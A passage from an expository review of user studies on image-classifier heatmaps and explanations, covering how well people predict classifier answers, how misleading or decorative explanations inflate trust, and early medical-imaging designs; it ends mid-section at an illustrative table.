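Asking people to predict a classifier's answers is a stricter test of heatmaps than asking whether they trust the classifier, because people can trust it without knowing how it behaves. Participants first study photographs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predict its answers for new photographs. If participants have learned from the heatmaps what the classifier relies on, they should do better than people who studied the same photographs and answers without heatmaps.

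Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, express the gain as a ratio:

utility = share of correct predictions with heatmaps / share of correct predictions without

In one experiment, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the classifier's answer correctly 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for those who saw no heatmaps. The ratio of these accuracies, called utility, is 1.34. A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Someone who always names the right animal will therefore score badly if the classifier often confuses huskies with wolves.

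The heatmaps must be removed before the test. Colin and colleagues point out that a method could otherwise get a perfect score by encoding the classifier's answer in the heatmap, for example with a bright left half for "husky" and a bright right half for "wolf". People would predict every answer correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses a variant in which participants study one image with its explanation, then predict the classifier's output when only some patches of that image are visible.

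People need a heatmap that is both faithful and readable to do well on such tests. A poor result alone doesn't show whether they learned a wrong rule from an unfaithful map or learned no rule because they couldn't decipher a faithful one.

People's reports of their own understanding are an unreliable substitute for testing their predictions. In an experiment by Kares and colleagues, 96 percent of participants agreed, after reading the instructions and practising, that they had a good understanding of how to judge classifiers with heatmaps. They then got 37 to 40 percent of their predictions wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people three times how well they understood an explanation method, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average rating was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, but fell to 3.5 once people saw their results. Several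 said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

Users who are satisfied with explanations may even perform worse. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people a language model's answers to questions about a text, half of them wrong, with various explanations such as highlighted words. People who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the model more tended to perform worse. Highlights from integrated gradients were rated least helpful, but the people who saw them had the highest average performance, though the differences between groups were not significant. Distrust helps when half of the answers are wrong, so the correlation might be weaker for a more accurate model.

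### Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME compared

In 2025, Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods in an online experiment with graduates in information and communication technology. They analysed 166 people (168 according to the text of the paper, 166 according to its tables), about half of whom had no experience with heatmaps. Each person saw only one kind of map. After three comprehension questions and two practice rounds, they completed 12 rounds, each about one category from the ImageNet collection. In every round, they did the following:

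1. They looked at three photographs of the category with their heatmaps.
2. They estimated what percentage of the category's photographs the classifier, a ResNet50, would label correctly.
3. They said which of six further photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
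| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the heatmaps, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier, 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

Grad-CAM users estimated the model's accuracy significantly better than both other groups. On single photographs, they did significantly better only than LIME users. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of those ratings alone would not have shown that Grad-CAM taught people more. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that guided backpropagation would come first in both ratings and performance.

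Grad-CAM's advantage is small, and part of it may come from how the maps were drawn. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's lay over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but those in the Grad-CAM group didn't have to match the map to the photograph in their heads.

A more serious limit is that nobody did the task without heatmaps. People can partly judge how hard a category is from the photographs alone, so even an average error of 18 points may be no better than they would have done without heatmaps. The experiment shows that people did slightly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, but not that Grad-CAM helped them.

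The instructions also gave participants the doubtful advice that a classifier is probably working well if the heatmap highlights distinctive features of the animal. One comprehension question required them to agree that a highlighted background means poor performance. But a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow can be right about nearly every husky in its test photographs. The experiment therefore partly measured how well this rule happened to work for 12 categories.

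### Tasks in which heatmaps helped

Colin and colleagues did include people who saw no heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed results from 723 after screening. Participants completed three sessions, each with five training images followed by seven test images. Besides six heatmap methods, the team tested a control map that highlighted conspicuous parts of the image without using the classifier. If people did better only because any coloured picture made them pay attention, the control map would help too.

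In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it told two plant families apart by their leaves, which people without training find hard. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last session.

| What participants studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
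|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

With huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people predict what the classifier would do significantly better than they could with no heatmap, over all three sessions. The control map didn't help, which is good evidence that the other maps conveyed something about the classifier. With leaves the gains were smaller, and they were significant only for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. With foxes no method helped.

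No method was best on every task. Grad-CAM's large, soft blobs work well for showing that a classifier relies on snow or grass, but showing that it relies on leaf veins or edges may require the finer detail of a gradient map. An engineer who picks a method because it did best on one task may therefore get little from it on another.

An older experiment found a much weaker effect. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples. These came from layer-wise relevance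 propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it.

People who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7 percent of the network's answers, compared with 55.1 percent for people who didn't. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have been right 71 percent of the time because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Showing people the network's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

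Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. They predicted its answer correctly for 79 percent of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 47 percent of its false alarms and 37 percent of the animals it missed. (The paper's conclusion gives the last two figures as 49 and 44 percent.) They expected the network to be right in 67 percent of cases, but it was right in 43 percent. Alqaraawi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about kinds of error because they didn't fully vary the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

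Yet the heatmaps changed what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people who had seen heatmaps mostly named features a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. These made up 84 percent of their answers, compared with 55 percent in the other group, which more often mentioned colour or background. So people can learn from heatmaps which features to mention and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

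### Judging whether the classifier is right

In practice, users often need to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and they can look at the heatmap as they do. Judging an answer is a different skill from predicting what the classifier will do. A person who knows birds well can spot a wrong label without knowing how the classifier arrived at it.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay people. Each person saw photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the score of the predicted class. Others saw either a heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier, or three similar training photographs with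 the same label. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM, while their results with the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar photographs than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that lay people can't tell the right breed from an almost identical one, so the extra pictures only lead them to accept a wrong label.

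The numbers come from a deliberately difficult set of photographs. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had slightly altered the photograph to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, more often than any group was on dog breeds.

Experts did not do better with heatmaps either. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right in 68.0 percent of cases and the six who used similar photographs in 76.7 percent. With so few people, the size of that gap is uncertain, but its direction matches the result for lay people.

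In Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues' *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (2023), 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt used a classifier's advice to decide what was edible. Those who also saw explanations made better decisions. But the explanations combined heatmaps with similar examples, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two had helped.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022), by much of the same team, tested Grad-CAM, similar examples and concept-based explanations separately in an experiment with 501 people. Similar examples improved decisions the most, and the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM might be less useful to ordinary users than expected. The effects varied from one mushroom to the next. Explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or believe a right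 one. Average effects are often close to zero, perhaps because explanations that make wrong answers look reasonable cancel out those that expose errors.

In the HIVE experiments, which involved 950 people in 19 groups of 50, Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on their own knowledge. People who were shown one of the model's predictions with its Grad-CAM map believed 72 percent of the correct predictions on bird photographs and 67 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers call this confirmation bias. However, no group judged the predictions without explanations, so people may have tended to accept predictions with or without a heatmap.

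Participants also saw the heatmaps of four bird species side by side and were asked which species was correct. When the classifier was right, people with Grad-CAM chose correctly in 71 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When the classifier was wrong, they chose correctly in only 26 percent. The predicted species' heatmap apparently looks more convincing than the others, which is useful only when the prediction is correct.

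HIVE also tested two part-based models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. When the classifier was right, people chose the correct species in 55 percent of cases with ProtoPNet and 34 percent with ProtoTree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's design doesn't suit such models, because participants aren't shown how strongly each part of the image matches a typical part, a number the model uses in its decision, and have to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. This objection doesn't apply to the Grad-CAM results, for which people only had to pick one of four maps.

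### Whether computed scores predict what people learn

If a computed score such as deletion or insertion could predict how much people learn from a heatmap, developers wouldn't need expensive experiments. Kares and colleagues checked this with seven scores. Apart from deletion and insertion, they used these:

- Monotonicity measures how well the attributions correlate with the class's probability as pixels are restored.
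- Entropy and sparseness measure how concentrated the map is.
- Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the photograph changes slightly.
- The energy pointing game measures what share of the map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object.

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures, although people using Grad-CAM did better at the task. Guided backpropagation's deletion score was 0.069, while Grad-CAM and LIME both scored about 0.127 (lower is better). Someone who chose between guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM by deletion score would have picked the one people learned less from.

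The team also checked, for each method separately, whether people estimated a category's accuracy better when its maps had better scores. The table lists the methods with a significant link, and "better" and "worse" refer to people's estimates.

| Score | Method with the best value | Better score, better estimates | Better score, worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation, LIME | |
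| Insertion | Grad-CAM | | LIME |
| Monotonicity | Guided backpropagation | | Guided backpropagation |
| Entropy | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | | Guided backpropagation, LIME |
| Sensitivity | LIME | | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Energy pointing game | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | |

Seven of the twelve links run opposite to the expected direction, but two of these probably come from misreading the sparseness score. Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness as meaning a concise map, but the software library they used gives more concentrated maps higher values. With that corrected, sparseness ranks the three methods in the same order as entropy, instead of the reverse, and both of its links run in the expected direction. Guided backpropagation would then lead on five scores, although its users still did worse than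 Grad-CAM's.

The remaining links are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each score had only 12 values per method, one for each category, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between categories. A single category that was hard to judge and happened to have unusual heatmaps could produce a link by itself.

Other experiments found even less of a connection. On the husky and leaf tasks, Colin and colleagues found that the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. Nguyen and colleagues compared the accuracy of people's decisions with three measures of how well a heatmap covers the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations for the other combinations of method and dataset were between −0.12 and 0.07. HIVE also found no meaningful relationship between people's choices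 and how well Grad-CAM's maps covered the object.

The results on deletion can be reconciled because Colin and colleagues compared different methods, while the links in the table compare different categories for the same method. A good deletion score might therefore show which of two LIME maps is easier to learn from, but not whether LIME or Grad-CAM is the better choice. The instructions may explain the difference in the results on object coverage. Kares and colleagues' participants had learned to expect an accurate classifier when the map highlighted the animal, so their estimates would be good wherever that rule held.

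A deletion score depends only on the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels, so it can improve without any change that a person would notice or could use. This doesn't mean that faithfulness is unimportant.

### Why the effects are often small

Colin and colleagues think the main reason is that a heatmap shows where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the viewer doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to their length, shape or fur colour. For huskies and wolves, the location was enough because anyone can see that the highlighted area contains snow.

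To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, using a program that approximates human judgements. The more similar the areas were, the less the heatmaps helped, and on the fox photographs the areas were very similar for every method. They also checked whether the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated than the others, and found no difference that could explain the failure. The number of errors can't explain it either, since the classifier was also wrong on half of the examples in the husky task. This makes the explanation plausible, but heatmaps failed in only one of the three tasks, and two kinds of fox are limited evidence for a general rule.

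Recent work on other models points to a related problem. Vision-language models score how well an image matches any piece of text. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, describe how their heatmaps often highlight a dog even when the text is "cat". Such a model represents each text as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and the arrows for related words point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between the arrows for "cat" and "dog", and the heatmap method is linear in the text's numbers, then

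map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + remainder

The remainder comes from the part of "cat" not shared with "dog". Across all pairs of ImageNet's category names, cos θ averaged 0.59. If the remainder were zero, the two maps would differ only in brightness. But the remainder can cancel some of the "dog" part, so the formula shows how such maps arise but not how common they are. A viewer who sees a highlighted snout can't tell whether the model detected something typical of cats or only something cats and dogs share.

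Heatmaps leave out other information people need to predict what a model will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that a map doesn't show how far the score would fall if a feature were missing, or whether two features only matter together. It also can't show properties of the whole image, such as blur or poor contrast. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little because there was little evidence to show, and people couldn't tell what the network had failed to find. Alqaraawi and colleagues propose adding information about the whole model, such as how sensitive the score for "cat" generally is to a visible nose.

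Sometimes people can't read the information a heatmap contains. BagNet, one of the classifiers in the HIVE experiments, makes a heatmap for each class, adds up its values and chooses the class with the highest total, so its heatmaps show exactly what decides the answer. Kim and colleagues showed people the maps for four bird species and asked which species the classifier had chosen. People only needed to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They chose correctly 50 percent of the time when the classifier was right and 30 percent when it was wrong, which is barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The maps were too similar to tell apart by eye, but printing the four totals would have shown people which species the classifier chose.

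The choice of photographs also matters. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people could easily predict the network's answer when its score was high, but could hardly predict it when the score was close to the threshold. They then used photographs with scores in between. With easier photographs, participants would have made better predictions for the same network and heatmaps, and the heatmaps might have had less room to help.

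Finally, the measured benefit of heatmaps depends on what they are compared with. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how often their participants would be right on ImageNet photographs in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. A simple rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 55 percent was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap up to 88.8 percent. Heatmaps therefore added up to about eight points over the rule and four over confidence alone. But the map made without the classifier brought people to within about two points of the best result, so most of the benefit did not come from information about how the classifier had decided. That map may simply have drawn people's attention to the object they were judging.

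## How the look and amount of explanation affect trust

Information about a classifier can raise people's trust in it without showing how it decides. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024) call a chart "trust junk" if someone uses it to build trust although it has "no meaningful connection with the underlying model or data". The term adapts "chart junk", an older name for decoration that makes a chart's content harder to read. A respected organisation's logo next to a prediction can be trust junk, because it may impress people but doesn't help them judge the prediction.

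Wall and colleagues collected nine common claims from a review of 65 papers about what makes people trust AI systems, including high accuracy, more views of the data and an attractive design. They compare each factor to a knob. A designer may turn it up with good intentions, but turning it too far produces trust that the system hasn't earned.

### Accurate facts about an unfair model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that they had deliberately made unfair. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. It ignored grades and all other information. On the records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7 percent of the time. That sounds impressive, but predicting a pass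 for everybody would have been right 94.8 percent of the time. (The model did worse because most of the Black men in the data had passed.)

The 83 participants each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. They were in three groups:

- The baseline group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
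- A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- A third group of 28 saw all of this, charts of the candidate's values on every feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

Everything on the screen was accurate, but Correll and colleagues had chosen it to distract. They charted every feature, which suggested that the model used them all. They also showed profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

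People given the most information agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. They also agreed with 89.3 percent of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3 percent in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, significantly higher than the baseline group's 16.8. The remaining group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either. People given the most information were also more satisfied with the explanation, with a score of 34.2 compared with 26.4 in the other groups.

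The results on fairness are weaker. Participants answered four questions about it on a scale from 1 to 7. On fairness towards different races, the baseline group rated the model 3.9 on average and both other groups rated it 4.8, a significant difference (p = 0.035). The differences on gender bias (p = 0.48), bias in general (p = 0.16) and ethics (p = 0.13) were not significant. The averages for these questions differed in the same direction, but with fewer than 30 people per group that could be chance. Even the result on race would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four questions.

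Participants' written comments were consistent with the ratings. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Only three people, one from each group, partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody identified it fully. One participant called the model fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

The experiment is good evidence that accurate but unhelpful information can increase agreement and trust. It doesn't show that the amount alone was responsible, because the third group's extra information was also misleadingly selected. Giving another group the same amount of useful information, such as how much each feature mattered, would have helped separate the effect of amount from the effect of selection. The agreement figures also cover all eight candidates, so they don't show how often people accepted the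 prediction that a Black man would fail. The experiment also didn't vary how attractive the explanations were.

Lakkaraju and Bastani had also made a biased model look acceptable, but they did it with rules that gave the wrong features as the basis for its decisions. Correll and colleagues got a similar effect without making any false statements.

### Explanations without content

In psychology experiments, people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one such as asking to use a copier "because I need to make copies". Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, investigated whether empty explanations from software can have the same effect. They tested a nutrition advice program on 30 people in three groups. One group got no explanations, one got real explanations, and one got "placebic"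 explanations, which had the form of a justification but no content.

Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations could produce a similar level of trust to real ones. But the experiment had about ten people per group and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Two other experiments found that poor explanations can reduce people's trust in a classifier. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations of individual answers. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see its answers.

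Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some got only an AI's prediction, and others also got a "bogus" explanation that was plausible but not faithful. Fewer people followed the AI when its prediction came with a bogus explanation. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition.

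The difference may depend on whether people can check an explanation against what they already know. Most people have opinions about songs and can see whether a heatmap marks the animal or the grass. Few can check why a program recommends one meal over another, or whether a law graduate's grades affected a prediction. None of these experiments varied this directly, so this is a guess.

When people reject bad explanations, they may be rejecting the ones that look unreasonable, which are not always the unfaithful ones. If so, their ability to reject bad explanations is less reassuring than it seems.

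Explanations may also leave trust unchanged or reduce it. Wall and colleagues cite experiments in which people understood an algorithm better after an explanation but trusted it no more, and others in which explanations reduced trust. Some users ignore explanations. In Kares and colleagues' study, three heatmap methods that look very different led to almost the same trust in the classifier.

### Cleaner heatmaps and simpler charts

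In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how heatmaps look by changing the classifier instead of the heatmap method. For each of several image collections, they trained one network normally, a second with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error, and a third with adversarial training and a layer that blurs its early feature maps. Gradient maps from the first network look noisy, those from the second are sparser, and those from the third are sparse but show more of the object's structure.

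The researchers showed the maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision, without identifying the networks. The students saw small pictures of clothing, everyday objects and animals. The table compares their ratings with the networks' accuracy and with a faithfulness score based on the pixel-removal test ROAD. Higher is better for all three measures.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and blurred |
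|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information", 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification", 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, objects and animals | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, objects and animals | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

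The students trusted the most accurate network least. They didn't know the networks' accuracy and had only the maps to judge by, which misled them. Their preference for the adversarially trained networks was justified in one respect, because those networks resist attacks much better. On clothing pictures that an attacker had altered, the adversarially trained networks were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the ordinary network. But students who judged the maps by their tidiness could not have known this either.

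Bhusal and colleagues' participants explained their choices by how plausible the maps looked. One praised a map because it "better matches the object", and others called the ordinary network's maps too noisy. But all three kinds of map are exact gradients, so the noise accurately reflected the ordinary network. The ratings differ a lot, although the faithfulness scores hardly differ on clothing and only a little on the other pictures.

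A preference for cleaner maps therefore shows that people find them easier to read and more convincing. Easier reading could be an advantage if it helps people predict the network's answers, but the experiment didn't test whether it does. Each student also saw all three kinds of map, while each participant in Kares and colleagues' study saw only one. Noisy maps may seem less trustworthy mainly when people can compare them with cleaner ones.

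Wall and colleagues cite an experiment showing that people trust a chart more when it is beautiful, for example when it has vibrant colours. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) links visual design to trust in a machine learning model and to how biased the model seems.

Adding information to a chart doesn't always make people trust it more. Wall and colleagues describe an experiment with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. People most trusted simple charts showing either a single forecast or a shaded range meant to contain the true value with 95 percent probability. These charts were also the least likely to lead people to predict the trend correctly. When the researchers relabelled the same range as 25, 50 or 99 percent, people did not adjust their trust in proportion, although a 25 percent range would miss the true value most of the time.

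When a chart showed several forecasts as separate lines, people trusted it more and made more correct predictions as the number of lines increased, until there were between six and nine. More lines didn't help further and made the chart harder to use. One participant distrusted charts with few lines because the forecasters might not have "investigated enough". Extra information may reassure people because it suggests effort, but only while they can still read the chart.

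### When the explanation and the advice don't match

The quality of an explanation doesn't always match the quality of the advice it supports. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm that can result. In the white-box paradox, a convincing explanation persuades people to accept wrong advice. In the halo effect, a bad explanation leads them to reject correct advice. The term "halo effect" comes from psychology, where it means that one trait of a person or thing affects how people judge its other traits.

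Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured the first kind of harm with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the overall effect in percentage points is

4.3p − 4.6(1 − p)

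This is positive if the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time. For an AI that is right in 90 percent of cases, it comes to a gain of about 3.4 points. So explanations can improve average accuracy even though they make people worse at catching the AI's errors. That may be a poor trade if the doctor is there mainly to catch those errors. (The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same for a more accurate AI.)

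To study the second kind of harm, Cabitza and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students of artificial intelligence. A simulated chatbot suggested an answer to each puzzle and explained it. Thirteen of the answers were correct, and six of these came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd one out, but explained that the other words were colours when they were the names of flowers.

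Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when the explanation was also good. Weaker students were affected more. But the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the puzzles were.

It is also unclear whether this was a halo effect as Cabitza and colleagues define it. Under their definition, bad explanations make people wary, but the students were not significantly less confident in their answers (p = 0.086). The researchers conclude that the students didn't notice the explanations were misleading. If so, the explanations may have confused the students' reasoning without making them suspicious of the chatbot.

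Wrong explanations might also do harm after people stop using the AI. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when false information distorts people's memory of an event. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, report a similar effect in people who learned from an AI. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture, first alone, then with one of four kinds of help, and then alone again. The AI's labels were always correct, but the wrong explanations, written by a language model, described features of the other styles.

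| Help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Change from first test, in points | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Labels only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Labels and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Labels and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues write in their abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, but their results don't support this for the final test. On that test, people who had seen wrong explanations were 9 points less accurate than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The gap was already about 7 points in the first test, before anyone had received help. People who had seen wrong explanations were also 2 points less accurate on the final test than people who had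 seen only labels, but this difference was not significant either.

The researchers also argue that accuracy fell sharply once the wrong explanations were removed. But it fell almost as much for people who had seen only labels, and some drop is expected when people lose access to correct answers.

The evidence for two other harms is better. During the collaboration, people with wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people with correct ones. Afterwards, they described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only labels. The twelve correctly labelled photographs may have taught them to recognise the styles, while the explanations taught them the wrong reasons. They trusted the AI about as much as people with correct explanations did (47.1 and 48.8 percent of the maximum, respectively), so they seem not to have noticed the problem.

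These explanations were sentences, so the result may not carry over to heatmaps, which don't give people a rule to remember. Sentences may also be easier to check for errors in reasoning. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. But *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* found that people considered deceptive explanations less credible when the stated reason didn't logically support the AI's verdict. Viewers can't check a heatmap this way because it contains no argument.

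### Telling people about a model's limits

Telling people what a model can't do might reduce unearned trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the United Kingdom and a classifier that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person judged 15 of its predictions, which came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction and the heatmap.

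The researchers then compared people's trust with six measures of how good the classifier was, such as its accuracy on the cases they had seen. Participants noticed the warning, but it did little to make their trust match the classifier's quality. For trust in single predictions, people who got the warning differed significantly from those without examples on only three of the six comparisons. For trust in the system as a whole, the differences disappeared once the analysis controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI and other background factors. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident, and people's trust didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases.

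Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experience matter much more than what they learn beforehand. The set of 15 cases people saw explained 31 percent of the variation in the gap between their trust in single predictions and the classifier's performance. The introduction they got beforehand explained only another 3 percent. But much of this difference may come from how they measured it. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 percent, whatever they see. If the classifier is right in 70 percent of one set and 50 percent of another, the gap is 0 for the first set and 20 points for the second. The set would then explain all of the variation, even though nobody had learned anything from it. The set explained 6.4 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained nearly as much, another 5.4 percent.

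More specific information can work better. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how well an AI performs on particular groups of inputs, for example that it often confuses two species of bird. In experiments with 225 people, covering fake reviews, satellite images and birds, these descriptions could make people's final decisions more accurate. They helped people spot the AI's failures and encouraged them to rely on it where it was more accurate.

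The warning about skin photographs applied equally to every prediction, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. A general warning may only lower trust in all predictions, which doesn't help when most are right. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog classifiers, in which a warning worked only when combined with a test for the specific shortcut.

Even a specific description helps only people who read it. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argue that designers of visual explanations have concentrated on increasing trust and on users who want to explore a model. They describe clinicians who unconditionally trusted a medical prediction system even when its developers knew some predictions were wrong. The system includes a gallery of similar patients, which explains well how it arrives at its predictions. The experts who had helped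 build the system liked the gallery, but other users neither opened it nor saw its value.

This is only the team's own experience, but it also suggests a limit to Correll and colleagues' results. Their participants were paid to look at a screen with profiles of similar candidates. People who use such a system at work may skip the profiles, so extra information, whether junk or a useful warning, might influence them less.

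## Experiments with doctors reading medical images

Unlike most participants in the experiments so far, doctors have years of practice in reading the images and can use it to check a heatmap. A radiologist who sees the colours fall on healthy tissue might realise that the classifier is wrong. But the colours might also make a harmless shadow look suspicious and make wrong advice more believable. To find out which happens, researchers need to give doctors the same advice with and without a heatmap, and analyse correct and incorrect advice separately.

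A made-up example with 100 cases shows why. The table gives the number of cases that doctors diagnose correctly.

| | Advice alone | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 4 |
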